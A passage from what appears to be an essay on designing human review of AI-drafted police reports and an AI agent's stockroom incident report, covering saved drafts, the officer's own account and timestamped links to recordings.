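The rule on first drafts responds to a gap in the records. In July 2025, EFF reported that Draft One didn't save its drafts. The officer copied the text into the report, and the original disappeared when the window closed. After that, the only way to tell which words came from the software was to ask the officer.

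A defense lawyer can compare the saved AI draft with the final report to see whether the officer or the AI wrote a disputed sentence. A department can also use saved drafts to look for officers who repeatedly submit them unchanged, though an unchanged draft may have been correct. Both checks happen after the officer has signed the report, and a defendant who pleads guilty early may never benefit from them. Requiring officers to certify the report's accuracy when they sign could catch errors sooner, but an officer who overlooks a false detail will certify it in good faith.

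### Designing the review

A better process would have the officer write or dictate what they saw, heard and did, including what the camera missed, before seeing the AI draft. Adams recommends that officers start with their own notes, have a language model turn them into a draft, and then edit every sentence. This takes time, but starting from an AI draft didn't save time in the Manchester trial.

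The software should keep the officer's account unchanged and list any conflicts between it and the draft. If the officer remembers a threat and the recording contains a denial, the report should give both, with their sources, because either the officer's memory or the transcript may be wrong.

Each claim in the draft then needs a link that plays the relevant seconds of the recording. Mustafa and Husain attach a time interval to every event and utterance to allow this, although they didn't test whether the links help people find errors. Playback should start a few seconds early so that the reviewer hears the question as well as the answer. In the Australian case, a link would have taken the officer straight to the woman's denial. Claims based only on the officer's memory should have a label instead of a link.

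The reviewer should start with the unclear points, while still fresh, including blocked views, faint speech, uncertain speakers and every inference. The reviewer should then check the claims that would do the most harm if false, such as those about weapons, threats, consent and who did what. An automatic checker's score can help set the order, but the reviewer should still see serious claims that score high.

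The same process works for the stockroom, though the manager wasn't there and has no memory of the event to record. Instead, the manager can watch the clip from 04:00 to 04:25 and write two or three sentences before opening the agent's report. The review screen would then show:

| Order | Statement to review | What the link opens | Question for the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The right hand is out of view from 04:10 to 04:13. | Clip, 04:08–04:15 | Is the hand hidden throughout? |
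| 2 | The person blocks the view of the shelf until 04:20. | Clip, 04:08–04:22 | Is any part of the shelf visible earlier? |
| 3 | The delivery note gives the quantity as "1?0". | Enlarged scan of the number | Can you read the middle digit? |
| 4 | The person may have removed the box (inference). | Clip, 04:03–04:22 | Do the observations support this, and what else could explain them? |
| 5 | A box is on the shelf at 04:05. | Clip, 04:03–04:07 | Is the box visible? |
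| 6 | The person wears a red jacket. | Clip, 04:10–04:13 | Is the color clear? |

The manager should answer each question separately, with "can't tell" as an option, because a single "approve" button makes it easy to skip checking. The last question should be what the report leaves out. The manager's own sentences can help answer it, since they may include something the agent never recorded.
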